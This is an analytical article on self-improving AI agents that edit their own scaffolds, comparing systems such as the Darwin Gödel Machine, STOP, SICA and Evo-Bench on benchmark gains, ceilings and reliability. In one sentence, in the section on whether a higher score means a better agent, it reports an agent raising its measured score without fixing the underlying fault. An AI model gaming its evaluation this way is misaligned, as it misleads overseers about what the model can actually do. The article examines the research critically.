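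The two agents also received different instructions from o1, the model that proposes the improvements. One proposal required that the old passage occur exactly once. The other was less specific, calling for editing by lines or tokens with safeguards for the surrounding code. The headings of these proposals appear to be swapped in the paper, because each proposal matches the code of the version named in the other's heading. The better tool is therefore partly due to o1's more precise proposal.

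### Search strategies and feedback

STOP's improvers don't work with files. They have a limited number of model calls to improve a program, and GPT-4 mostly wrote strategies for using those calls. Zelikman and colleagues describe several, though not every strategy made it into a winning improver:

- Beam search, the most common, keeps a list of the best programs so far and tries to improve each of them.
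- Genetic algorithms alter programs and combine parts of them. Many of GPT-4's versions changed random characters or spliced text together, which almost never produces working code. The better ones had the language model make the changes.
- Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse program in order to escape a dead end, and does so less and less often as the search goes on.
- Bandit methods treat candidates like slot machines with unknown payouts. They suit noisy scores because they balance retesting promising candidates against trying uncertain ones.

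GPT-4 also wrote an improver that splits a program into its functions and works on one at a time. Suppose a program has five independent parts and the model gets each right half the time. A complete attempt is correct about 3% of the time, and ten complete attempts include a correct one about 27% of the time. Ten attempts at each part produce a correct version of every part over 99% of the time. The improver still has to find the right combination, which is easy only if it can test the parts separately.

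One improver from a ten-round run combines several of these ideas. It keeps the three best programs, alternates between exploring and refining, and gradually lowers the model's sampling temperature. Its list includes the original program, so unlike the seed improver, it never returns one that scored lower than the original.

In Meta Agent Search, the best agents mainly add feedback on draft answers. The best ARC agent gets comments from simulated experts on qualities such as efficiency and simplicity, and comments that imitate human feedback. The meta-agent's names for its designs can be exaggerated. For example, the second-best math agent is called "Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop", although the framework only handles text.

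This elaborate feedback helped GPT-3.5 more than it helped stronger models. Hu and colleagues also tested an agent with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision:

| Agent on ARC | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate feedback | 13.7 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Simpler feedback, more revision | 12.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |
| Self-Refine (hand-made) | 6.7 | 23.0 | 39.3 |

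Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 is worse at judging and revising its own answers and therefore needs more help. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the elaborate agent did no better than Self-Refine, a published design in which the model criticizes and corrects its own answer.

### How much is new

The best case for originality comes from STOP, the oldest of these systems. It used a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021. GPT-4's beam search resembles tree of thoughts, which other researchers published in 2023. Zelikman and colleagues knew of no earlier scaffold that used simulated annealing, and the papers they cite on combining language models with genetic algorithms also came out after the cutoff. GPT-4 therefore proposed these scaffolds without having seen them in its training data, though tree of thoughts came out before STOP did.

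The underlying search methods are decades old, however, and standard in optimization textbooks. GPT-4's contribution was to apply them to language model calls. The prompt also suggested this approach, since it contained a program, a scoring function and a request for a better program.

Meta Agent Search had more prior work to build on. Its archive started with published designs, and its prompt encouraged the meta-agent to draw on academic papers. Most of the techniques in the best ARC agent, including multiple drafts, self-criticism and combining answers, were already in that starting archive. The agent's simulated experts resemble role assignment, another published technique. The combination may be new, but no single part is clearly new.

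The DGM's editing tools are even closer to existing work. In late 2024, Anthropic described the scaffold it had used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. The scaffold had a shell and an editing tool with the commands view, create, str_replace, insert and undo_edit. The DGM's winner on SWE-bench has the first three, and its winner on Polyglot has all five, under the same names. The seed's tool descriptions also share much of their wording with Anthropic's. The seed looks like Anthropic's scaffold with partial viewing and editing removed, which the search later restored.

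Anthropic reported 49% on the full benchmark with its scaffold, close to the 50.0% that the DGM's best agent reached on 200 tasks. The DGM shows that an agent can repair a deliberately simple scaffold without a programmer's help, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent can find designs that programmers have not already found.

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, sort the DGM's changes into six types, which match the six edits on SWE-bench. They consider a new editing command or a way of ranking solutions stronger evidence of self-design than a different number of retries, because the first two change how the agent works. They credit people with the seed, including its shell and editing tool, and the AI with the later designs. But the seed's code already contained the function that judges solutions and the code for running regression tests, so Edit 5 only connected parts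 that people had written.

### Repeated ideas and broken versions

The separate DGM run on Polyglot produced much the same features in a different order. Its first edit allowed up to three attempts, giving the agent the test results of earlier attempts before each new one. The second added the ability to view a range of lines, replace a passage, insert text and undo an edit. The third changed how insertion works, and the fourth made the test reports more detailed.

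Similar edits also appear in other systems. SICA wrote its own tools for partial editing, and the winners from Group-Evolving Agents and its version of the DGM shared at least four of nine important tool changes. Agents with the same gaps and the same model would be expected to make similar repairs, so the overlap does not necessarily mean that these are the best possible designs. Both DGM runs started from nearly the same seed with the same weakness, and both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the edits.

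Some winning edits contain mistakes. After the third Polyglot edit, the insertion command places text below the chosen line and accepts no line number lower than 1, so it can no longer insert text above the first line of a file. The first Polyglot edit counts passed tests partly by searching the output for "ok", so a line containing "not ok" counts as both a pass and a failure. The fourth edit added better methods for three languages but kept the faulty count as a fallback. These agents still won because the search selects for the total score, and a flaw can survive if the rest of the agent is good enough.

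Of the 80 child agents in the DGM's SWE-bench run, 41 worked, and only six of those are in the winning agent's lineage. Its code contains nothing from the other 35, but some of them were still worth trying because there was no way to tell in advance which branch would win.

It is harder to say how many of the working versions were redundant, because none of these teams reports how many near-duplicates its archive contains. Two versions with the same purpose can also behave quite differently, as versions 6 and 24 did. Even the winning lineage has some overlap, since edits 5 and 6 both rewrote the loop that edit 1 introduced.

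### New abilities and extra attempts

The edits raise scores in two ways. Some give the model an ability it lacked or could use only awkwardly, such as replacing a single passage of text. Others have the agent use more computation on each task, mainly through extra attempts.

SICA shows that better tools can raise an agent's score without raising its cost. Between the seed and version 15, its SWE-bench score tripled. Its average cost per task across all benchmarks fell by about a tenth, even though it processed about 25% more text per task.

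Gains from new abilities tend to come early and then run out. Once an agent can replace a passage reliably, a second tool for the same purpose adds little. The total gain also depends on how much the seed lacked, so a deliberately simple seed makes early improvement faster. A stronger base model may need fewer of these tools. The top models on Vals AI's leaderboard got their scores using only a shell.

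Extra attempts follow a different pattern. If each attempt solves a task with probability p, the attempts are independent and the judge always recognizes a correct solution, then k attempts solve the task with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 40.5%, the score of version 24, this gives 64.6% with two attempts, 78.9% with three and 87.5% with four. The second attempt adds 24 percentage points, the third 14 and the fourth 9, although each costs about as much to run as the first.

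The actual winner reached only 50.0% with up to three attempts. Some tasks are probably too hard for the model no matter how often it tries, so the attempts are far from independent. The judge can also pick a wrong solution. Regression tests mainly check that existing features still work, so passing them is weak evidence that the agent has fixed the new bug. A better judge might therefore raise the score more than a fourth attempt would, but the published scores do not show how often the agent passed over a correct solution for a wrong one.

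Gains from extra attempts have no clear end point, but they become increasingly expensive. A search that does not penalize cost can keep raising its score for a while by allowing more attempts, without any new idea. SICA's utility formula discourages this by penalizing cost. An agent whose cost rose from $2 to $6 per task would have to solve 20 percentage points more tasks to keep the same utility, even if it took no longer.

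STOP limits the number of model calls, so its search strategies have to use those calls more efficiently. Gains of this kind can also run out once the improver wastes few calls.

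## How far the frozen model limits the gains

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench in 80 iterations, or 0.375 points per iteration. At that rate, it would gain the remaining 50 points and reach the maximum score of 100% in about 133 more iterations. Any long enough run must therefore level off, even if its base model could support further improvement.

The slowdown would probably start well before the agent solved every task. Suppose every 80 iterations fix the same share of the remaining failures. The actual run cut failures from 80% to 50% of the tasks, so another 80 iterations would cut them to about 31%, and 80 more to about 20%. The gains would shrink from 30 percentage points to 19 and then 12, even though the search would still be fixing the same share of the remaining failures. A flattening curve alone is therefore no evidence that the search has used up the frozen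 model's abilities.

### A bound on the total gain

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, put this argument in general form. If an agent starts at a score of V₀ and cannot rise above a ceiling B, then its gains η in all rounds together satisfy

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀.

An agent that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% can gain at most 40 points, however many rounds it runs. Its gains must eventually shrink toward zero, but the ceiling doesn't determine when. The score could rise by 10 points, stay flat for 50 rounds and then jump by 20 when the agent builds a useful tool.

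To apply the bound to an agent with frozen weights W, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions:

- Rewriting the scaffold can widen the set of changes the agent can reach, even though W stays the same.
- No scaffold that the model can build will raise the score above some limit V*(W).

The researchers give the example of an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and reuses it in later rounds. The agent can then check patches it could not check before. Under the two assumptions, such an agent can improve beyond the limits of its original scaffold, but it still levels off at or below V*(W). Only a change to the model's weights or architecture can raise V*(W). The researchers verified the algebra with the proof assistant Lean, but they have not proved the assumptions.

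The ceiling counts only scaffolds that the model can build. Otherwise it would always be 100%, because a scaffold could contain a list of the right answers. This restriction also means that a frozen model can limit a run in two ways. It may be unable to solve a task even with an excellent scaffold, or it may be unable to design that scaffold. Many experiments use a task model to solve the benchmark tasks and a separate editing model to write the edits, so researchers can change one and keep the other.

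Nobody can directly measure V*(W), the best score the frozen model can reach. But if the same model can score higher than a plateau, the plateau was below that limit. SICA's results on AIME and GPQA stayed flat below what o3-mini scored on its own, and Organon's scores rose above earlier plateaus after it revised its search.

### Four rounds on 55 issues

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also measured how gains shrink in practice. They gave mini-SWE-agent four rounds to fix each of 55 issues from SWE-bench Lite, using either Claude Sonnet or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In later rounds, the agent received either nothing from its previous attempt, only its previous patch, or that patch and a list of the tests that still failed. They ran each combination of issue, model and feedback five times, for a total of 1,650 runs. They scored each patch by the share of tests it passed.

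| Measure | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, average gain in best score (points) | 9.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet, average gain in best score (points) | 15.6 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| Haiku, unfinished runs that improved (%) | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| Sonnet, unfinished runs that improved (%) | 42 | 36 | 22 |

The gains shrink as they would if there were a ceiling, but we can't determine the cause from these data. The average gains include issues already solved, which add nothing because the loop stops once an issue's tests pass. The lower two rows exclude those issues, but the remaining ones are harder. For Sonnet, the number of runs that could still improve fell from 113 to 49 out of 275.

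The agent also revised only its patches and left its scaffold unchanged. The experiment therefore shows diminishing returns within a fixed scaffold, but it cannot show whether rewriting the scaffold would have led to further gains.

A similar slowdown occurs without AI. In 401 AI-assisted programming sessions at one company, the amount of changed code tended to fall from commit to commit, and it fell in much the same way in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. People also make large changes first and polish later, so this kind of slowdown can occur without a fixed limit on what the programmer can achieve.

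The agents in the benchmark test tended to fail on the same issues. At least one issue went unsolved in all 30 combinations of model, feedback and run, and 23 of the 55 issues went unsolved in a majority of them. Further attempts with the same models share the same weaknesses, which may be one reason why the Darwin Gödel Machine's repeated attempts at a task helped less than independent attempts would have.

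Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe, but did not run, an experiment that could separate the possible causes. It would keep the model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search the code, and one that can write new tools and keep them for later rounds. Each would go through every round on the same issues, even after a success. The researchers would then count the issues each scaffold solves at least once in many attempts. A richer scaffold widens what the frozen model can reach if it solves issues that a simpler one never does, but not if it only solves the same issues sooner.

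### Another model in a finished scaffold

Putting a different task model into a finished scaffold is an easier experiment. Zhang and colleagues did this with both of the Darwin Gödel Machine's winning agents:

| Winner's search | Task model | Seed agent (%) | Winner (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
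| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2 | 30.7 | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 | 1.2 |

On SWE-bench, the three models scored almost the same in the seed agent but very differently in the winning agent. The seed's scaffold evidently limited the scores, since a newer Claude model did no better in it than the older one. In the winning agent's scaffold, the newer model scored 9.5 points higher, so the choice of model also affected performance there.

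A better model can also raise the score of a mediocre scaffold, so this doesn't show that 50% was the ceiling for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other scaffolds provide slightly better evidence of a ceiling. With the same model, OpenHands solved 51.0% of the same tasks, and Anthropic's own scaffold solved 49% of the full benchmark. Scaffolds near a ceiling would have nearly equal scores, as these three do. But the three also have similar tools, and a different kind of design might have done better.

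On Polyglot, the models' scores differed widely in the seed agent and less in the winning agent. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the seed agent raised the score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly above what o3-mini reached after 80 iterations of the search.

The tasks themselves probably explain much of the difference between the benchmarks. A SWE-bench task may require changes to several files in a large project, while a Polyglot task mostly requires writing one file from scratch, for which the seed's whole-file editor is good enough. Better tools could therefore help Claude models a lot on SWE-bench but only a little on Polyglot.

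That does not explain why o3-mini gained 16.5 points on Polyglot. The search may have found edits that suit o3-mini's particular weaknesses, but o3-mini also reached 28.9% on Polyglot with the scaffold that the search developed for Claude on SWE-bench. o3-mini seems to need help that the Claude models don't need and that almost any better scaffold provides.

Memorization could also have contributed to the gains. Zhang and colleagues consider SWE-bench more likely than Polyglot to appear in training data. A model that has memorized a fix still has to apply it to the right file, and better tools make that easier. None of their experiments tests whether memorization contributed.

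Chance is unlikely to explain the contrast. On Polyglot, the gain with each Claude model is about three tasks out of 225, so the true gain could be zero or several points, but is unlikely to be 16. Zhang and colleagues conclude from both sets of results that the improvements generalize across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot gains are too small to add much evidence.

Wang and colleagues tested the Huxley-Gödel Machine's winning agent with a larger model on all 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. With GPT-5 mini, the seed agent solved 44.0% and the winning agent 49.0%, a gain of five points from the search. Replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 in the winning agent added another 8.3 points, bringing the score to 57.3%. They do not report a score for the seed agent with GPT-5, so we can't tell whether the evolved scaffold still helps with GPT-5, or by how much.

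### Which task models gain most

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the task model and the editing model separately in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*. An agent works through a series of tasks while an editing model updates the scaffold. The editing model can change written instructions called skills, and on one benchmark also prompts and memories, but not the tools or the control code. The benchmarks include MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of external software services, and SkillsBench, which covers tasks from many fields.

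| Task model | SWE-bench start (%) | MCP-Atlas start (%) | SkillsBench start (%) | SWE-bench gain (points) | MCP-Atlas gain (points) | SkillsBench gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 25.0 | 4.7 | 19.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 42.4 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.1 |
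| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 54.0 | 24.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 61.0 | 25.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

On SWE-bench, the two models of middling strength gained far more than the weakest and the strongest. The model that gains most depends on the benchmark, since Qwen3-235B gained the most on SWE-bench but the least on SkillsBench. Each gain is the best result from three editing models, so the smallest gains may be partly luck.

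Qwen3-32B, the weakest model, often failed to use what the editing model had written, which limited the gains from better instructions. On SkillsBench, it loaded a skill in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it did load one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus. In one case, it treated a skill's list of steps as a finished script, ran it once and gave up when it failed, although the skill included alternatives.

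Lin and colleagues attribute the small gains of the strongest models to a ceiling effect. On SkillsBench, at least, Opus still failed about two-thirds of the tasks after the edits, so the ceiling there cannot be the maximum score of 100%. Opus may have been close to the limit of its own ability, or it may have needed new tools that the editing model was not allowed to build.

Other findings are mixed. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites an earlier result in which the weakest task model benefited most. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) tested one frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on games of different difficulty from the BALROG set and found consistent gains in the moderately difficult ones. The model's reasoning mode was on for rewriting the scaffold but off during play, to keep its ability at each step fixed.

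### Nine models edit the same scaffold

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the task model fixed and varied the editing model. In the main comparison, the task model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which started with a simple scaffold whose only working tool was a shell. Each editing model had up to 20 iterations, 1,000 steps and 48 hours to improve the scaffold. The editing models had access to results on 160 tasks, and the final scores come from 448 others.

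Search tasks require web research or expert knowledge, office tasks involve documents and spreadsheets, and general tasks include handling email. Search and office tasks each count for 40% of the overall score, and general tasks count for 20%.

| Editing model | Search | Office | General | Overall | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed) | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 | none |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 | 6.2 |
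| Kimi K2.7 Code | 34.5 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 38.7 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.4 | 39.1 | 48.4 | 39.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.8 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 39.4 | 9.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 56.3 | 41.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36.3 | 37.8 | 59.4 | 41.5 | 11.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 | 16.6 |
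| None (human-built) | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 17.8 |

All nine models raised the scaffold's score, by 6.2 to 16.6 points. Every run used the same frozen task model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the task model cannot explain why Gemma's run ended ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most runs ended well below the score DeepSeek-V4-Flash could reach with a better scaffold.

The human-built scaffold, which uses a separate published design for each kind of task, scored 47.5. The two best runs came within two points of it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They may have been close to the task model's ceiling, or they may have missed the same improvements as the human designers. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes a clearer gap on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, where systems built with human guidance showed that stronger scaffolds were possible for some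 of the same models.

Most of the improvement in Evo-Bench came from adding a web search tool, which the seed lacked. Search tasks account for at least three-quarters of each run's overall gain. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote tools that search the web, fetch pages and remove scripts and other clutter from them. On office tasks, no run gained more than 3.3 points, and two runs' scores fell.

The gains are probably larger than they would be on an ordinary benchmark, because Huang and colleagues chose tasks where results depend on the quality of the scaffold. They identified these tasks using 12 earlier scaffolds, nine of which came from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. Those three models then took the top three places. They may be the best editing models, but the choice of tasks may also favor the kind of scaffold they write.

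GPT-5.6 Sol had the top result, but its own model calls cost over $500. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each cost under $40, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got its 9.4 points for less than a dollar.

### Early peaks and harmful late edits

Several runs found their best scaffold early and then made it worse. Huang and colleagues traced three of the lower-scoring runs in detail, using scores on the 160 visible tasks:

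| Editing model | Best score | Iteration | Submitted score | Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49.7 | 10 | 45.4 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.5 | 3 | 42.6 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 45.9 | 13 | 45.9 | 13 |

At iteration 15, Qwen3.6-27B added a faulty answer checker that crashed 159 of the 160 tasks, and the score fell to 0.3. The model repaired most of the damage but never reverted to its best version. It treated the remaining 4.3-point gap as noise. Scores for identical code had varied by up to 2.2 points between tests, so noise could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

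DeepSeek V4 Pro reached its peak score after adding search and file tools. It then adjusted prompts and filters. Over the whole run, it looked at the detailed records of its task attempts only four times. One later edit required at least three searches per task, which tripled the running time without improving the score.

Kimi K2.7 Code was more careful and undid its harmful edits. After iteration 13, it tried seven more changes, mostly to prompts, checklists and step limits, and none helped. It then restored its best version.

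Two of these three runs thus lost points because the editing model failed to go back to an earlier, better version. As with Gödel Agent, an outer program that returns the best stored version would have prevented this. It would not have helped Kimi, whose search stopped finding improvements at a score that other editing models surpassed with the same task model.

Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 with limits of 10 iterations in 24 hours, 15 in 36 hours and 20 in 48 hours. Both models' final scores on new tasks rose with each extension, which suggests that neither had reached a ceiling after 24 hours. But the researchers ran each experiment only once. In the main comparison, Qwen3.7-Max stopped after 15 of its 20 iterations, so raising the limit from 15 to 20 may have made no difference to it.

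They also report that the average of the running-best curve rose with the budget. This is weaker evidence, because a longer run raises that average even if it finds nothing new. If a curve climbs for five iterations and then stays flat, the flat part makes up half of a 10-iteration run and three-quarters of a 20-iteration run.

### Matching the editing model to the task model

Huang and colleagues also ran the search with two other task models:

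| Task model | Seed | Edited by Qwen3.7-Max | Edited by GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | 27.9 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 48.4 |

The weakest task model gained the most and the strongest gained the least, but the strongest still had the highest final score. Improving the scaffold raised scores about as much as switching to the next stronger model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with its best scaffold nearly matched DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the seed scaffold, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its best scaffold beat GLM-5.2 with the seed scaffold.

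GLM-5.2 gained 10.4 points when it edited its own scaffold, compared with 4.7 when Qwen3.7-Max edited it. General tasks more than account for the difference. On these, Qwen3.7-Max's edits lowered GLM-5.2's score from 73.4 to 46.9, while GLM-5.2's own edits raised it to 80.3.

Huang and colleagues take these results as evidence that evolved scaffolds transfer between models, but they appear to have run a new search for each task model. If so, the results show that an editing model can improve scaffolds for different task models, not that a finished scaffold works equally well with all of them.

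Lin and colleagues found much smaller differences between editing models, at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. The small Qwen3.5-9B even produced larger gains on SkillsBench than Claude Opus 4.6 (3.8 points against 2.3). In one case, the two models wrote nearly the same instructions for a filtering step the agent had missed.

The two teams probably disagree because their editing models had different jobs. Many models can write down a step that an agent forgot, but building a working web search tool is harder. Lin and colleagues also score each task before the editing model learns from it, so their results include early tasks that the agent solved with an almost unchanged scaffold. Including these tasks makes the differences between editing models look smaller.

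Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite a related result by Xue and Yang, who let a model organize the improvement process. A strong model did better this way than with fixed procedures, while a medium one did worse. The editing model's strength thus seems to matter more when the model has more freedom.

### Training the model after the search stalls

If the score stops rising because the model is frozen, changing the model's weights should raise it again. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited the scaffold around GPT-OSS-120B until progress stalled, then switched to training GPT-OSS-120B on the task.

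| Task | Start | Scaffold edits only | Scaffold edits and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the criminal charge in Chinese court cases (% correct) | 13.5 | 50.0 | 70.1 |
| Speeding up a program for a graphics chip (1,500 divided by microseconds) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from gene activity data (quality from 0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Training raised every score after scaffold edits had stopped helping, but on the gene task the frozen model had not reached its limit. The improvement there came from two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could have added those lines to the scaffold without any training, and the score plateaued at 0.241 because the search never tried them. Hebbar and colleagues' own description of the task therefore contradicts their conclusion that training gives the model knowledge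 no scaffold can supply.

The result on court cases is hard to interpret for a different reason. GPT-OSS-120B wrote programs to classify the cases rather than choosing the charges directly, and during training it received rewards based on these programs' scores on the test cases themselves. Some of the increase from 50.0% to 70.1% may therefore come from fitting those 913 cases. The scaffold search also used the test scores, so neither figure is a proper held-out result.

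Speeding up the graphics program is the task where the frozen model is most likely to have limited the gains. Scaffold edits cut the running time by only about an eighth, to 12,483 microseconds, and training the model then cut it to 1,017. The trained model wrote code that used the chip's memory well, which the untrained model had never done with any scaffold in the run. But a stronger editing model might have put such code into the scaffold. Hebbar and colleagues also did not continue the scaffold search alongside the training, so they cannot rule out that more edits would have closed part of the gap.

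## Whether a higher score means a better agent

A benchmark score can rise without the agent becoming more useful. Its edits to itself may help on some tasks and hurt on others, or make every attempt more expensive. They may also help only on the tasks used to guide the search, which is one possible reason the Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent did worse on the full benchmark. In one Darwin Gödel Machine run, an agent raised its measured score without fixing the underlying fault.

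### Reliability and coverage

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang and colleagues gave evolved agents and their seeds eight attempts at every task and calculated two scores. Reliability, or Avg@8, is the share of all attempts that succeed. Coverage, or Pass@8, is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once. An invented example with four tasks shows how the two can move apart:

| Task | Successes before the edits | Successes after the edits |
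|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability | 12 of 32 (37.5%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Coverage | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The edited agent is better for someone who needs a right answer on the first try, but someone who can check answers and retry may prefer the old agent, which occasionally solved task C.

### Sixteen runs with gains and losses

Wang and colleagues compared four methods, all with GPT-5.4 and 20 generations per run. Two of them, AHE (from *Agentic Harness Engineering*) and hyperagents, mainly re-engineer the agent's implementation. The other two, A-Evolve and GEPA, mainly turn lessons from earlier attempts into changes. They ran each method from two starting agents, mini-SWE-agent and Codex. The method could edit mini-SWE-agent's source code, but with Codex it could change only the prompts, skills, settings and outer code. The tasks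 were 97 customer-service cases at a bank (τ³-Banking) and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.

The table compares each run's final agent with its seed:

| Benchmark and scaffold | Method | Reliability (points) | Coverage (points) | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Cost per attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, mini-SWE-agent | AHE | +5.4 | +11.3 | 15 | 4 | +14 |
| | Hyperagents | +5.2 | +3.1 | 13 | 10 | +5 |
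| | A-Evolve | −1.2 | +1.0 | 7 | 6 | −11 |
| | GEPA | +0.8 | +4.1 | 10 | 6 | +26 |
| Banking, Codex | AHE | +5.9 | +6.2 | 12 | 6 | +13 |
| | Hyperagents | +6.6 | +9.3 | 11 | 2 | +12 |
| | A-Evolve | −2.2 | +1.0 | 9 | 8 | −3 |
| | GEPA | −0.8 | −3.1 | 6 | 9 | −1 |
| Terminal, mini-SWE-agent | AHE | +4.4 | +1.1 | 4 | 3 | −17 |
| | Hyperagents | +1.8 | −1.1 | 3 | 4 | −14 |
| | A-Evolve | +2.1 | 0.0 | 2 | 2 | +1 |
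| | GEPA | +2.7 | +2.2 | 4 | 2 | −9 |
| Terminal, Codex | AHE | +2.1 | +1.1 | 5 | 4 | +9 |
| | Hyperagents | +2.7 | −3.4 | 2 | 5 | +25 |
| | A-Evolve | −2.0 | −2.2 | 1 | 3 | +16 |
| | GEPA | −1.8 | −3.4 | 2 | 5 | +14 |

Reliability rose in 11 of the 16 lineages, and coverage rose in 10. All 16 agents solved some tasks that their seed had never solved, but no longer solved some that it had.

Some of this turnover would occur without any edits. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If the same agent were tested twice this way on 20 such tasks, it would seem to gain about five tasks and lose about five. Wang and colleagues do not report how many tasks an unedited seed gains and loses between two tests.

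Other changes are too large to be luck. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to recover a damaged database. The Codex seed failed all eight attempts. In the one the researchers inspected, it lost the log file it needed while looking at the database. After evolution with GEPA, the agent copied the file first and succeeded seven times. On a banking task about disputed payments, mini-SWE-agent fell from seven successes to one after evolution with GEPA. In the failed attempt the researchers inspected, it filed the disputes with the wrong date.

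The reliability gains are also uneven. Success rates varied by about three points from one pass through the tasks to the next. Given that variation, only five of the 11 gains exceed twice their standard error, and all five come from AHE and hyperagents.

Eight of the 11 more reliable agents cost more per attempt than their seeds, but they can still cost less per task if they need fewer attempts. On the banking tasks, AHE's version of mini-SWE-agent covered 56.7% of the tasks with four attempts each, for about $3.60 per task. The seed needed eight attempts and $6.20 per task to cover 54.6%. The searches themselves cost between $720 and $2,370 each.

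These scores include the 50 tasks per benchmark that supplied the feedback guiding the search. On those tasks, reliability rose by about 2.8 points on average. It rose by about 1.6 points on the held-out tasks, so more than half the gain carried over.

Results on other benchmarks were mixed. The terminal agents also attempted DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. Seven of the eight covered more tasks than their seeds, but all four versions of mini-SWE-agent became slightly less reliable. With Codex, AHE raised coverage from 77.0% to 85.0% while reliability stayed at 45%. Seven of the eight banking agents lost coverage on other customer-service tasks, but by at most one percentage point, and their seeds had already covered over 96%.

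### The same edit in a weak and a strong agent

An edit that helps a weak agent can harm a strong one, as Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *TransHarness*. Suppose an agent solves a share p₀ of its tasks, and an edit fixes a share r of its failures and breaks a share q of its successes. The score changes by

Δ = (1 − p₀)·r − p₀·q.

An edit that fixes 10% of failures and breaks 5% of successes can raise a weak agent's score but lower a strong one's. An agent that starts at 20% gains 8 points and loses 1, for a net gain of 7. An agent that starts at 80% gains 2 points and loses 4, for a net loss of 2. A curve can therefore also flatten while the quality of the edits stays the same. To keep improving, a strong agent needs edits that break very few successes.

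### Parents and combined edits

To find out which agents make good parents, Wang and colleagues had each of the 16 final agents produce three new versions with the same editing procedure. They compared the parents in groups of four, and the agents in each group shared a benchmark and scaffold. In one group, the best parent's new versions averaged 19.6 points higher than the parent. In another, every parent's new versions were worse on average, and the best parent's averaged 2.0 points lower.

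The highest-scoring agent was not the best parent in any of the four groups, but this is only weak evidence that scores are misleading. If scores were unrelated to later improvement, the same result would occur about a third of the time. The comparison is also biased against parents whose scores were high by luck, as it is in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs.

The researchers also checked how often three existing selection rules would have picked the best parent. On the terminal tasks, the rules would have picked it 56% and 60% of the time with the two scaffolds, compared with 25% for a random choice. On the banking tasks, they would have picked it only 9% and 18% of the time.

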